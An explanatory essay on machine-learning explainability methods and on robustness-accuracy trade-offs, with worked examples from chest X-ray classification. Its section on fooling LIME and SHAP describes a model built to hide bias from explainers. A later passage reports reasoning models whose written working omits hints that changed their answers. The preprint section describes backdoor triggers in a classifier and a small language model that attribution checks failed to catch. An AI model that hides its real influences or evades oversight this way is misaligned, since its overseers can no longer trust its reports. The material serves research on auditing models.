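A robustness test can show that a marker in the corner of an X-ray changes the classifier's answer, but only if the testers think to alter the marker. With explanation methods, testers can look for such dependencies without guessing them in advance. These methods come in several kinds, and an explanation that helps one person may be useless to another.

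### Who needs an explanation, and for what

| Who asks | Question | What the explanation must get right |
|---|---|---|
| A developer looking for faults | Does the output depend on the lungs or on the markers? | What the model computes, however absurd it looks |
| A scientist | Which signs on an X-ray predict severe illness? | The model, and also the disease |
| A radiologist | Should I accept this diagnosis? | Whether this particular output is likely to be wrong |
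| Someone contesting a decision, such as a refused loan | What would have changed the outcome? | The changes that would really reverse it |

Many explanations never reach the last two groups. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites a survey by Bhatt and colleagues, which found that organisations often used explanations only for their own troubleshooting.

The groups also need different amounts of detail. A complete list of a network's parameters and calculations is perfectly faithful, but nobody can follow it, and every shorter account leaves something out. Schuster and Boge (2025) suggest in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that developers need a more faithful account, while someone deciding whether to trust a single prediction usually needs one that is easier to understand.

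### Whether proven accuracy is enough

The philosopher Alex London doubts that medicine should demand explanations from AI. *Explainable machine learning practices* (Ratti and Graves, 2022) describes his view that medical AI can be trustworthy without them if it meets strict empirical standards. London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that this was false. London would limit each model to tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, and he warns that a blanket preference for simpler models could harm patients.

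In a much-discussed case, Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This matched the records, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved lives. But a hospital that used the ratings to decide whom to send home would have put these patients in danger. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate but transparent model, in which they could see the weight on asthma and correct it. London replies that the network correctly predicted who dies under current care, and that the mistake would be using it to predict who would die without that care. He is right about the distinction, but somebody still has to notice it, and that is easier with a model people can read.

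Ratti and Graves accept much of London's position but ask for a different kind of explanation. They argue that regulators need to know how developers built a model and why they made each technical choice, because different designs serve different purposes and the choices depend partly on values. For instance, the pneumonia team would have to justify counting "possible pneumonia" as a positive label, or treating a missed case as worse than a false alarm. Such an account might have exposed the asthma problem without anyone looking inside the network.

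Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) offer another reply in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*. They argue that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. If they do, the more accurate system may go unused.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls for interpretable models in all high-stakes decisions. She argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot match a black box completely, because a perfect match would make the black box unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user does not know which cases those are.

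An explanation can predict every output of a model and still misdescribe how the model produces them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses only age and criminal history can produce outputs that race helps to predict. Rudin objects that the approximation could not show whether COMPAS depended on race, though she does not claim to know that it ignores race.

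Complexity also causes mistakes when people use a model. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, so if clerks have a 1% chance of mistyping each one, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong shows less than it seems to. A road map leaves out most of a landscape without being wrong about the roads. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, make a similar point, and add that experts' explanations of their own judgements often don't match how they reached them. The comparison helps only if users know what an explanation leaves out, which is what the checks described below try to establish. (Whether interpretable models are accurate enough to replace black boxes is a separate question, covered later.)

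### The main kinds of explanation

An interpretable model needs no separate explanation. Rudin's example is a list of three rules that predicts rearrest from age and the number of past crimes. Anyone can apply the rules by hand, so nobody has to check whether an explanation is faithful to them.

*Feature attribution* scores each input by its importance to one output. A saliency map does this for the pixels or regions of an image. The simplest version uses the gradient of the output, rather than the error, with respect to each input. A variant multiplies each gradient by the input's value. LIME, a popular method that works with any model, alters the input many times, records the outputs and fits a small linear model to the results. SHAP, also popular, estimates Shapley values, which are calculated in the next part.

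A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change that would have led to a different output. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants by doubling their income in tens of thousands of pounds and adding their years in the current job, and approves anyone who scores at least 10. Someone with an income of £30,000 and two years in the job scores 8. Either another £10,000 or another two years would be enough, so an explanation that mentions only income leaves out an option. With images, the smallest change that alters the label usually produces an adversarial example, which is no use to a radiologist. Researchers therefore have to restrict the search to realistic images, for example with a generative network like the one DeGrave and colleagues used.

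Researchers can also study a network's internal components by recording which ones respond to, say, a cloudy lung, then switching those off to see whether the output changes. Much recent work of this kind concerns language models.

### Working out a Shapley value

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint project among the partners. When it is used to explain a model, the partners are features and the proceeds are the model's output. Suppose a chest X-ray shows a cloudy patch in the lung and a marker in the corner. The team blacks out neither, one or both, and records the classifier's estimated probability of pneumonia each time. It is 0.2 with neither visible, 0.5 with the patch alone, 0.4 with the marker alone and 0.9 with both.

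The credit for each feature depends on which one the team reveals first:

- If the patch comes first, it adds 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and the marker then adds 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.
- If the marker comes first, it adds 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, and the patch then adds 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5.

The Shapley value is the average over all orders, which gives the patch 0.4 and the marker 0.3. Together they account for the whole rise from 0.2 to 0.9. With n features there are 2ⁿ combinations to try, more than a million for 20 features, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

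To do the calculation, the team must decide what "absent" means. Healthy lungs look dark on an X-ray because they are full of air, so a black rectangle over the patch resembles healthy lung, while a mid-grey one resembles a mild cloudy patch. Suppose the team fills the gaps with grey and gets the outputs in the last column.

| | Black means absent | Grey means absent |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither | 0.2 | 0.4 |
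| Output with the patch alone | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output with the marker alone | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Output with both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Shapley value of the patch** | **0.4** | **0.15** |
| **Shapley value of the marker** | **0.3** | **0.35** |

The model and the X-ray are the same in both columns, but the more important feature changes because the Shapley values are calculated against an X-ray of clear lungs in one column and an X-ray of slightly cloudy lungs in the other. Both results are correct, so a paper that reports Shapley values has to state what the input was compared with.

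The same choice affects *integrated gradients*, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image x̄ to the real image x. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the formula as

(x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ [gradient of the output at x̄ + α(x − x̄)] dα,

where the baseline stands for the absence of features. If a pixel has the same value in both images, the first factor is zero and the pixel gets no credit. With a black baseline, a completely black pixel can therefore never count as important, although an unusually dark area is one sign of a collapsed lung.

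### Randomising the model

If an explanation describes what a model has learned, it should change when the learning disappears. To test this, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the saliency maps before and after. They also shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network had learned nothing general about the images, so its maps should have differed from those of a properly trained one.

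| Method | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient | The map changes |
| GradCAM, a coarse map based on the last convolutional layer | The map changes |
| Guided BackProp, a gradient with negative parts removed at each layer | Almost no change |
| Guided GradCAM, which combines the previous two | Almost no change |
| Integrated gradients and gradient × input | The map looks similar, but positive and negative values change places |

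Guided BackProp produced maps much like those of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without training. A developer could not use such maps to find a fault in a model, because a network with random weights would produce nearly the same maps.

Multiplying by the input explains the mixed results in the last row. For a linear model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂) and gradient × input is (w₁x₁, w₂x₂). If x₂ is a black pixel with value 0, its product is 0 whatever the weight. For a picture of a white digit on a black background, every method that multiplies by the input therefore produces a map that shows the digit's shape, even for a random network. A person looking at the map may recognise the digit and believe that the network has recognised it too.

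*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the test's outcome depends on the images and the task. In its experiments, each image contained two objects, and one model was trained to classify the first object and another to classify the second, so the correct region to highlight was known. Guided BackProp did as well as the plain gradient. Both highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps differed from those of a random network. Failing the original test is therefore a reason for caution, but it does not prove that a method is useless for every task.

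Passing the test shows only that the map depends in some way on the weights. The pneumonia team can run a stricter test by adding a small marker to every positive training image, confirming that the resulting model's output depends on the marker, and checking whether the explanation method identifies it. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring cite later work by Adebayo and colleagues in which explanations could fail to reveal such spurious cues.

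### Agreement between methods

When the correct explanation isn't known in advance, people often compare several explanation methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee described a refused loan for which one explanation treated a past bankruptcy as a reason for the refusal and another treated it as a reason against refusal.

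Krishna and colleagues turned the interviewees' criteria into six measures. *Feature agreement* is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and *rank agreement* is the share that also have the same rank in both. Suppose one method's top three features are the lung patch, marker and collarbone, in that order, and another's are the marker, patch and image border. Feature agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is 0. To interpret feature agreement, a reader also needs to know the total number of features, because two random lists of five out of ten features share half their entries on average.

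Tests of six explanation methods on four datasets confirmed that the methods often disagreed. In a separate survey of 24 data scientists, 86% of the responses either described an arbitrary rule for resolving disagreements, such as picking a favourite method, or showed that the respondent did not know how to resolve them.

Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they can measure different things. For the output 2x₁ + x₂ at x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 1, the gradients are 2 and 1, so the first feature seems more important. Gradient × input gives 0.2 and 1, so the second does. The gradient measures how fast the output changes with each feature, and the product measures how much each feature contributes to the current output. The disagreement goes away if the data scientist decides beforehand which of these matters.

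Schuster and Boge warn that methods that agree may all give the same wrong explanation, so each method must first be shown to be consistent by itself. Agreement is good evidence only when the methods have different weaknesses, and some methods are nearly identical. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that, for a common type of network under certain conditions, the methods ε-LRP and DeepLift are equivalent to gradient × input, so matching maps from all three would count as one piece of evidence.

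### Small changes to the input

Another check is whether an explanation stays the same when the input barely changes. Leventi-Peetz and Östreich (2022), in *Deep Learning Reproducibility and Explainable AI (XAI)*, applied GradCAM to a photograph of a spaniel and a kitten. The network gave "cocker spaniel" a probability of 57%, and the map for that class highlighted the dog's head. The maps for "toy poodle" (8%) and "Persian cat" (0.5%) highlighted the area around the paws. After the researchers removed the part of the picture with the paws, the map for "Persian cat" moved towards the cat's head, and the map for "toy poodle" highlighted two spots outside the dog.

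However, the probabilities also changed, with "Persian cat" rising to 3% and "toy poodle" falling to 1.8%. If the network depended on the paws, its calculation changed when they disappeared, and a faithful map had to change too. This single photograph therefore doesn't show whether GradCAM or the network is unstable.

A better test changes the image while keeping the model's output almost constant, then looks for large changes in the explanation. Adebayo and colleagues cite two papers that show how to manipulate saliency maps in unintended ways. The test has a limit, because a model can give the same output for different reasons on two similar images. Requiring the explanation to stay the same in such cases would favour unfaithful explanations.

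### Models built to deceive an explainer

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) shows how a company could make the explanation of a biased model look harmless. LIME and SHAP test a model on altered inputs, many of which are unrealistic because the methods change features independently. An altered loan application might combine an age of 19 with 30 years in the same job. A dishonest lender can therefore train a second model to recognise unrealistic inputs. The system then decides by race for real applicants and by some innocent feature for unrealistic inputs. Because most of the altered inputs are unrealistic, the explanation reports the innocent feature.

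An explanation can implicate a feature that the model may not use, as in the COMPAS example, or hide one that it does use, as Slack and colleagues show. Inspectors can make a feature harder to hide by testing only realistic combinations, such as pairs of real applications that differ in one respect. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes building a defence into the explanation methods, though a lender who knows the new method could try to adapt to it, as attackers adapt to defences in robustness research.

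### What attributions cannot show

Some limits apply even when nobody is cheating. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) studies methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. It is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of its attributions for each model. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

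With a single feature, completeness alone determines the attribution. If the output is 0.2 at the baseline and 0.9 at the patient's actual value, the attribution must be 0.7, whether the output is still rising at the patient's value or has passed a peak and is falling. A person contesting a decision wants to know whether a slightly higher value would raise or lower the output, but can't learn this from the attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that, for sufficiently flexible models, a test that uses only such attributions to distinguish certain kinds of local behaviour can do no better than guessing.

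Attributions also hide how features interact. In the Shapley example, the outputs were 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, so the patch and marker together add more than the sum of their separate effects. Outputs of 0.2, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 involve no interaction but give the same Shapley values of 0.4 and 0.3.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a separate impossibility result that applies even to very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes giving credit to groups of features instead of single ones. In the example, crediting the patch and marker together would reveal their interaction. The direct way around the theorems is to ask a precise question and rerun the model. To find out whether a brighter patch raises the output, a researcher can brighten the patch and compare the outputs.

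### Whether explanations improve decisions

A faithful explanation may still not help the person who reads it. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring review experiments in which explanations helped people and others in which they did not. In the most relevant one, Senoner and colleagues asked radiologists to find lung lesions on chest X-rays with help from an AI system. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they also saw saliency maps. They followed the system more often when it was right and overruled it more often when it was wrong. Wang and Yin found that explanations helped people predict how changes to the input would affect a model's output.

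Other results are less encouraging. Eiband and colleagues found that placebo explanations, which contain no information about the recommendation, could lead people to report as much trust as real ones did. Vered and colleagues found that explanations sometimes increased *automation bias*, the habit of following a machine instead of checking. Krishna and colleagues cite work by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which even supposedly interpretable models could make people worse at detecting and correcting a model's mistakes.

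These findings are compatible because the experiments measure different things. A hypothetical calculation for the pneumonia classifier shows how accuracy can rise while supervision gets worse.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs the radiologist accepts | 874 of 920 | 911 of 920 |
| Wrong outputs the radiologist overrules | 40 of 80 | 16 of 80 |
| Final accuracy | 91.4% | 92.7% |

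The explanations improve the overall result because they make the radiologist more likely to follow the classifier, which is usually right. The same compliance would do harm at a hospital where the classifier is often wrong. A study should report results separately for cases where the classifier is right and cases where it is wrong. It should also include a group that sees the output without an explanation and a group that sees a placebo explanation, so that readers can tell whether the content of the explanation made the difference. Senoner's radiologists improved on both kinds of case, which is more convincing than a rise in overall accuracy alone.

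Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring suggest ways to reduce automation bias, such as having doctors record their own judgement before they see the system's output. This may also discourage busy doctors from using the system.

### Explaining language models

A language model represents each piece of text as long lists of internal numbers, its activations. Single numbers seldom have a clear meaning, so researchers use *sparse autoencoders* to rewrite each list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Training minimises

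(error in rebuilding the activations) + λ × (total strength of the entries used),

where a larger λ favours fewer entries. Researchers then label each entry by looking at the texts that activate it most, such as passages about lungs.

Tests in 2025 showed the limits of these labels, persuasive though they can be. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect properties of a text from the dictionary entries. These probes did not consistently beat other simple methods, including probes trained on the original activations. A Google DeepMind team reported similarly disappointing results in detecting harmful requests and gave the method lower priority. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues found that automated interpretability ratings of the entries were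 similar for trained and random networks. Adebayo and colleagues had found the same weakness in some saliency maps.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues from such results that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical hypothesis, test it against alternatives and state its uncertainty. The title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found "active" spots in its brain because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for their number. A search through 10,000 dictionary entries has the same problem. If each entry has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing related to pneumonia by luck, about ten will appear related even if none is. A random network is a useful control, but beating it is a low standard because an explanation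 can depend on training and still be wrong.

The written working of a reasoning model is an explanation too. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether this working is faithful by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. Where the hint changed the model's answer, the working mentioned the hint in an average of 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

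The experiment shows that stated reasoning can omit a decisive influence, but the written steps may still affect the answer. To test whether they do, researchers can cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the steps matter, though something unstated may too. The written reasoning is therefore more reliable for finding arithmetic errors than for ruling out a hidden influence.

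### Whether tests of predictions can replace explanations

London's position depends on how much tests of accuracy can establish. In an August 2026 preprint, *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis claim to prove that such tests can never be enough. Their proof uses a feature v that is always 0 in the test data. One model ignores v, and a second adds W × v to the first model's score, for some large weight W. The two models give identical outputs on every test case, so their accuracy, calibration and any other measure based on those outputs are identical too. When v is 1 in real use, the second model goes wrong. In a simulation with W = 8, its accuracy fell from 82% to 41%.

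The proof is correct, and it is a clear case of the underspecification described earlier. For the pneumonia classifier, v might be a marker that neither of the two original hospitals uses. But the theorem covers only tests on data where v is 0, so it doesn't support the statement in the preprint's abstract that detecting the failure requires access to the model's decision mechanism. A tester who pastes the marker onto ordinary X-rays can detect the failure from the outputs alone. The hard part is thinking of the marker, and access to the parameters helps with that when the model is simple enough to read.

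The preprint's "explanation fidelity" also differs from faithfulness as used here. It measures how closely a model's pattern of attributions matches a reference pattern from a trusted model. If the model has changed, even a perfectly accurate explanation of it would score badly. The measure is useful for detecting change, but it requires a trusted reference and cannot show that an explanation is true.

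The experiments give some support to using both kinds of check. Shakhovska and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which Telegram messages people would forward most. As the news changed from January to May, the results of a check on the predictions worsened while the attributions remained fairly stable. When they reduced the training data from 4,000 messages to 300, the attributions changed a lot while the results of the prediction check barely changed.

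The proposed check on attributions did less well against deliberate attacks. The researchers planted a rare cue in the training messages, after which adding the cue to a message made the classifier give the attacker's desired answer 88% of the time. The attributions drifted from 0.10 to 0.18 on the preprint's scale, still below its alarm threshold of 0.20, so the check would have passed the compromised model. In a second experiment, with a small language model, a planted phrase controlled the answer in at least 99% of cases. When the phrase was absent from the input, neither the predictions nor the attributions showed any trace of the fault, which the researchers report as a limit of their method.

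## When robustness costs accuracy or generalisation

Training a model to withstand altered inputs usually makes it less accurate on unaltered ones. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) measured this loss on CIFAR-10 in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. An ordinary network labelled 92.2% of the unaltered test images correctly. Adversarial training lowered this to 89.6% when each pixel could change by up to 2/255, to 86.5% at 4/255 and to 79.6% at 8/255, but accuracy under attack at those limits rose from below 1% to 69.9%, 57.8% and 41.9%.

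Adversarial training made networks more accurate on unaltered images too when there were few training images, especially of handwritten digits, because the altered copies of those images served as extra examples. As the training set grew, the benefit shrank and then became a loss of accuracy. Researchers disagree about whether better methods and more data could remove this loss or whether it is inherent in the task.

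### A task on which no classifier can have both

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task in which robustness and accuracy unavoidably conflict. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p, say 95%. Many weak features each equal ηy plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each one has the right sign only 51% of the time. But the noise in their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so the average has the right sign 99.9% of the time.

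Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by 2η, or 0.06. The attacker can shift the average of the weak features from ηy to −ηy, which gives them the same distribution as the opposite label. The strong feature hardly changes. The accuracy of a classifier that averages the weak features drops from 99.9% to 0.1%, while one that uses only the strong feature stays at 95%.

No cleverer combination of the features escapes the problem. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with an accuracy of at least 1 − δ on unaltered cases has an accuracy of at most

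δp/(1 − p)

under this attack. For a classifier that is 99% accurate (δ = 0.01), the limit is 0.01 × 0.95/0.05, or 19%. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of unaltered cases. A classifier that errs in only 1% of all cases must get at least four fifths of that 5% right, which means following the weak features against the strong one.
2. Under attack, the strong feature is still right in 95% of cases, but the weak features now point the other way. Each of these cases looks exactly like an unaltered case of the opposite label in which the strong feature is wrong.
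3. The classifier treats the two alike, follows the weak features and errs at least four fifths of the time. It is right in at most a fifth of the 95%, which is 19%.

In the other 5% of attacked cases, every feature indicates the wrong label. A classifier could get some of these right only by making mistakes on easy unaltered cases, and the proof shows that this cannot raise its total accuracy under attack above 19%. The limit is 38% for a classifier with 98% accuracy on unaltered cases, 76% at 96%, and 95% at 95%, which a classifier using only the strong feature achieves.

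The limit depends on several assumptions. The strong feature has to be imperfect, because the limit disappears at p = 1. The last few points of accuracy must come entirely from features that the attacker can reverse, and the attack has to be large enough to reverse them. If the attacker could change each feature by only half of η, the averaging classifier would still be right 93% of the time. The amount of training data does not affect the limit, which applies even to a classifier that knows all the probabilities exactly.

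The theorem therefore proves that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but not that photographs or X-rays have the structure that causes this. People seem to recognise photographs both accurately and robustly, which suggests that photographs lack that structure. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore.

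### Choosing the balance with TRADES

A training method called TRADES lets researchers set the balance between the two goals. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start by splitting a model's error under attack into two parts. One is its error on unaltered images. The other is the share of images that the model labels correctly but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. TRADES looks for parameters that minimise the average of

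L(f(x), y) + β × [max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))],

where x′ is any allowed alteration of the image x and L measures how far two outputs, or an output and a label, differ. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second penalises any change in the output when the image changes, whether or not the output was correct. Setting the weight β to zero gives ordinary training. With a very large β, a model that always gives the same answer can come out best.

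Zhang and colleagues trained a modest network on CIFAR-10 at ten settings of β, with changes to each pixel limited to 0.031 (about 8/255). The table shows five of these settings.

| β | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As β rises, each point of accuracy gained under attack requires a larger loss on unaltered images. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 3.4 points and raises it under attack by 15.0. Raising β from 2 to 5 lowers the first by 3.5 points and raises the second by only 2.4. If someone attacks a share q of the images a model receives, its overall accuracy is (1 − q) times its accuracy on unaltered images plus q times its accuracy under attack. The first increase in β therefore improves overall accuracy only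 if attackers alter more than about 19% of the images, and the second only if they alter more than about 59%. Few hospitals would expect either rate, though a wrong answer on an attacked image may do more harm than an ordinary mistake.

On handwritten digits, an easier task, the same range of settings raised accuracy under attack from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by only a quarter of a percentage point. The trade-off between robustness and accuracy therefore depends heavily on the task. All these attacks were versions of PGD with a fixed number of steps, so a stronger test such as AutoAttack would probably give lower accuracy under attack.

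### Whether real images have the same structure

In the constructed task, the two labels overlap once the attacker has moved the features. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) examined whether images of different classes are close enough for this to happen. An attacker with limit ε can make two images identical only if no pixel differs between them by more than 2ε, so the researchers searched four datasets for the closest pairs with different labels.

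| Dataset | 2ε at the usual limit | Closest pair within the training set | Closest test and training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures for the last two datasets exclude a few duplicates and very noisy images. Apart from those images, every pair was too far apart for an attacker to merge.

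Yang and colleagues prove that if all possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that stays perfectly accurate when images are changed by up to r. The classifier measures the distance from an image to each class and picks the nearest. An altered cat image is at most r from the nearest genuine cat image and at least r from every dog image, so the answer stays "cat". They conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy comes from current training methods and is not inherent.

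The measurements don't support so strong a conclusion. The classifier in the proof needs the distance to every possible cat, but a real model has only the cats in its training set. A new cat may be 0.22 from the nearest training dog and even further from the nearest training cat. Separation in a sample is also weak evidence about the distribution it came from. If someone drew 50,000 cases from Tsipras and colleagues' own task, with its 10,000 weak features, any two cases would differ by chance by more than 4 in at least one feature, far more than the 0.12 gap that two attacks could close. The sample would easily pass the separation test, even though the theorem guarantees a conflict between accuracy and robustness on this task. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements concern the available images and don't imply perfect accuracy on the whole distribution.

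Their experiments give better support to the claim that methods are at fault. The most robust networks did much better on their training images than on test images, both with and without an attack. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed these gaps for TRADES and a related method and improved test accuracy both with and without an attack. The networks trained without dropout had therefore not reached the limit of what is possible.

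### Shortage of data

Robust learning may simply need more examples. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that even in a simple task it can take far more training examples than ordinary learning, whatever the algorithm or type of model. In this task, unlike the one above, a classifier with enough data can be both accurate and robust. A team that sees only the drop in accuracy cannot tell whether it has too little data or a task in which accuracy and robustness conflict.

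Not all of the extra images need labels, because the second term in TRADES compares two of the model's outputs without using the correct answer. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, similarly split the error under attack into accuracy and stability, and used unlabelled images to improve robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives a version of TRADES in which an ordinary classifier first labels the extra images. The robust model then learns to match those labels and to keep its output steady when the images change. The pneumonia team could use this method to train on thousands of X-rays that no radiologist has labelled, though the robust model would also copy the first classifier's mistakes.

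*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof by Chen and colleagues that a larger training set can widen the gap between a robust model and an ordinary one. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, review evidence that models have to memorise rare but valid examples to do well on similar new ones, and that this memorisation makes them more vulnerable to attacks. For example, if a model has memorised a case of pneumonia with an atypical shadow, smoothing its response around that case could remove all it has learned about that form of the disease.

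Progress since 2019 suggests that much of the early loss in accuracy was avoidable. The larger TRADES network of that year had an accuracy of 84.9% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 56.6% under attack, while an ordinary network in the same study reached 95.3% on unaltered images. The leading model in Bunzel's list of July 2026 reaches 93.6% on unaltered images and 75.3% under AutoAttack, which is a tougher test. A fixed trade-off between the two goals could not explain a rise in both. The loss on unaltered images has shrunk from about 10 percentage points to about 2, or to about 5 if the comparison is with the best ordinary model that Recht and colleagues tested in 2019, which reached 98.4%.

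Bartoldson and colleagues' near-record networks relied on huge numbers of generated images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also stresses that robust classification depends heavily on the amount of training data. Some of the remaining gap may be permanent, since some attacked images mislead people too. A hospital with 20,000 X-rays is likely to be held back by a shortage of data long before it reaches any permanent limit.

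### Robustness to one change at the expense of another

A model can become more robust to one change to its input and less robust to another. Suppose a cloudy patch on an X-ray raises the brightness of 100 pixels by 0.1, and a classifier has to tell it from clear lung. Scanner noise adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each pixel, and a change in exposure brightens the whole image by 0.1. Three simple rules each use a cutoff halfway between clear and cloudy.

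| Rule | Error rate under noise | Effect of the brighter exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Average brightness of the patch | 0.6% | Clear lung looks cloudy |
| One pixel in the patch minus one pixel outside it | 43% | None |
| Average of the patch minus average of an equal area outside it | 3.9% | None |

Averaging cancels noise but not a change that affects all pixels alike. Subtracting single pixels cancels the shared change but leaves all the noise. If the team trained only on noisy images, the classifier would learn the first rule and fail when the exposure changed. The third rule handles both changes, with slightly lower accuracy under noise, so the team should train on both before deciding that robustness to one conflicts with robustness to the other. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) examines this kind of conflict, between robustness to noise and robustness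 to fog and contrast changes, by looking at how fine or coarse the altered detail is.

The choice of attack can change which model appears more robust. With the larger TRADES network, raising β from 1 to 6 increased accuracy under PGD from 49.1% to 56.6%, but reduced it from about 84% to about 81% under two other attacks, C&W and LBFGS. Those two attacks, as Zhang and colleagues ran them, did little damage to either version of the network, so the version with better accuracy on unaltered images stayed ahead. A model trained for the worst case may be the wrong choice where only weak disturbances occur.

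Success against small attacks also does not show how a model will cope with a natural shift, such as a move to another hospital. The constructed task shows why adversarial training could help or hurt in that case. Suppose the strong feature is a bold marker that matches the label in 95% of cases at the home hospitals and in 50% elsewhere, and the weak features are faint signs of disease that look the same everywhere. Adversarial training discards the faint signs because an attacker could reverse them. The resulting model would be 95% accurate at home and 50% elsewhere, while an ordinary model that used the faint signs would remain 99.9% accurate. If instead the sign of disease were a large shadow and the shortcut were the scanner's faint texture, adversarial training would help. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence made a network steadier under ordinary changes, but they tested artificial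 alterations, so their result does not establish what happens at a new hospital.

### Whether better ordinary accuracy carries over

If robust training does not guarantee accuracy under natural shift, the simplest alternative is to improve ordinary accuracy, which often carries over to shifted data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained over 3,000 models of many kinds and compared each one's accuracy on familiar and shifted data. They converted each accuracy to a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, because percentages bunch up near 100. When they plotted the converted accuracies against each other, the points lay close to a straight line for many shifts. R² measures how well a line fits, from 0 when it explains none of the variation to 1 when it fits perfectly.

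| Familiar data | Shifted data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A rebuilt test set | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | A rebuilt test set | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |

Models can lose accuracy under a shift even when their results fall on a line. In a simple mathematical model of the shift, Miller and colleagues derive a line through the origin whose slope depends on how much weaker the signal becomes relative to the noise. With a slope of 0.7, a classifier with 92% accuracy on the original distribution would have about 83.7% on the shifted one, and a classifier with 90% would have about 81.5%. The better classifier stays ahead, but both lose more than 8 points. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, longer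 training, other hyperparameters or more images from the same source moved models along the line but not above it.

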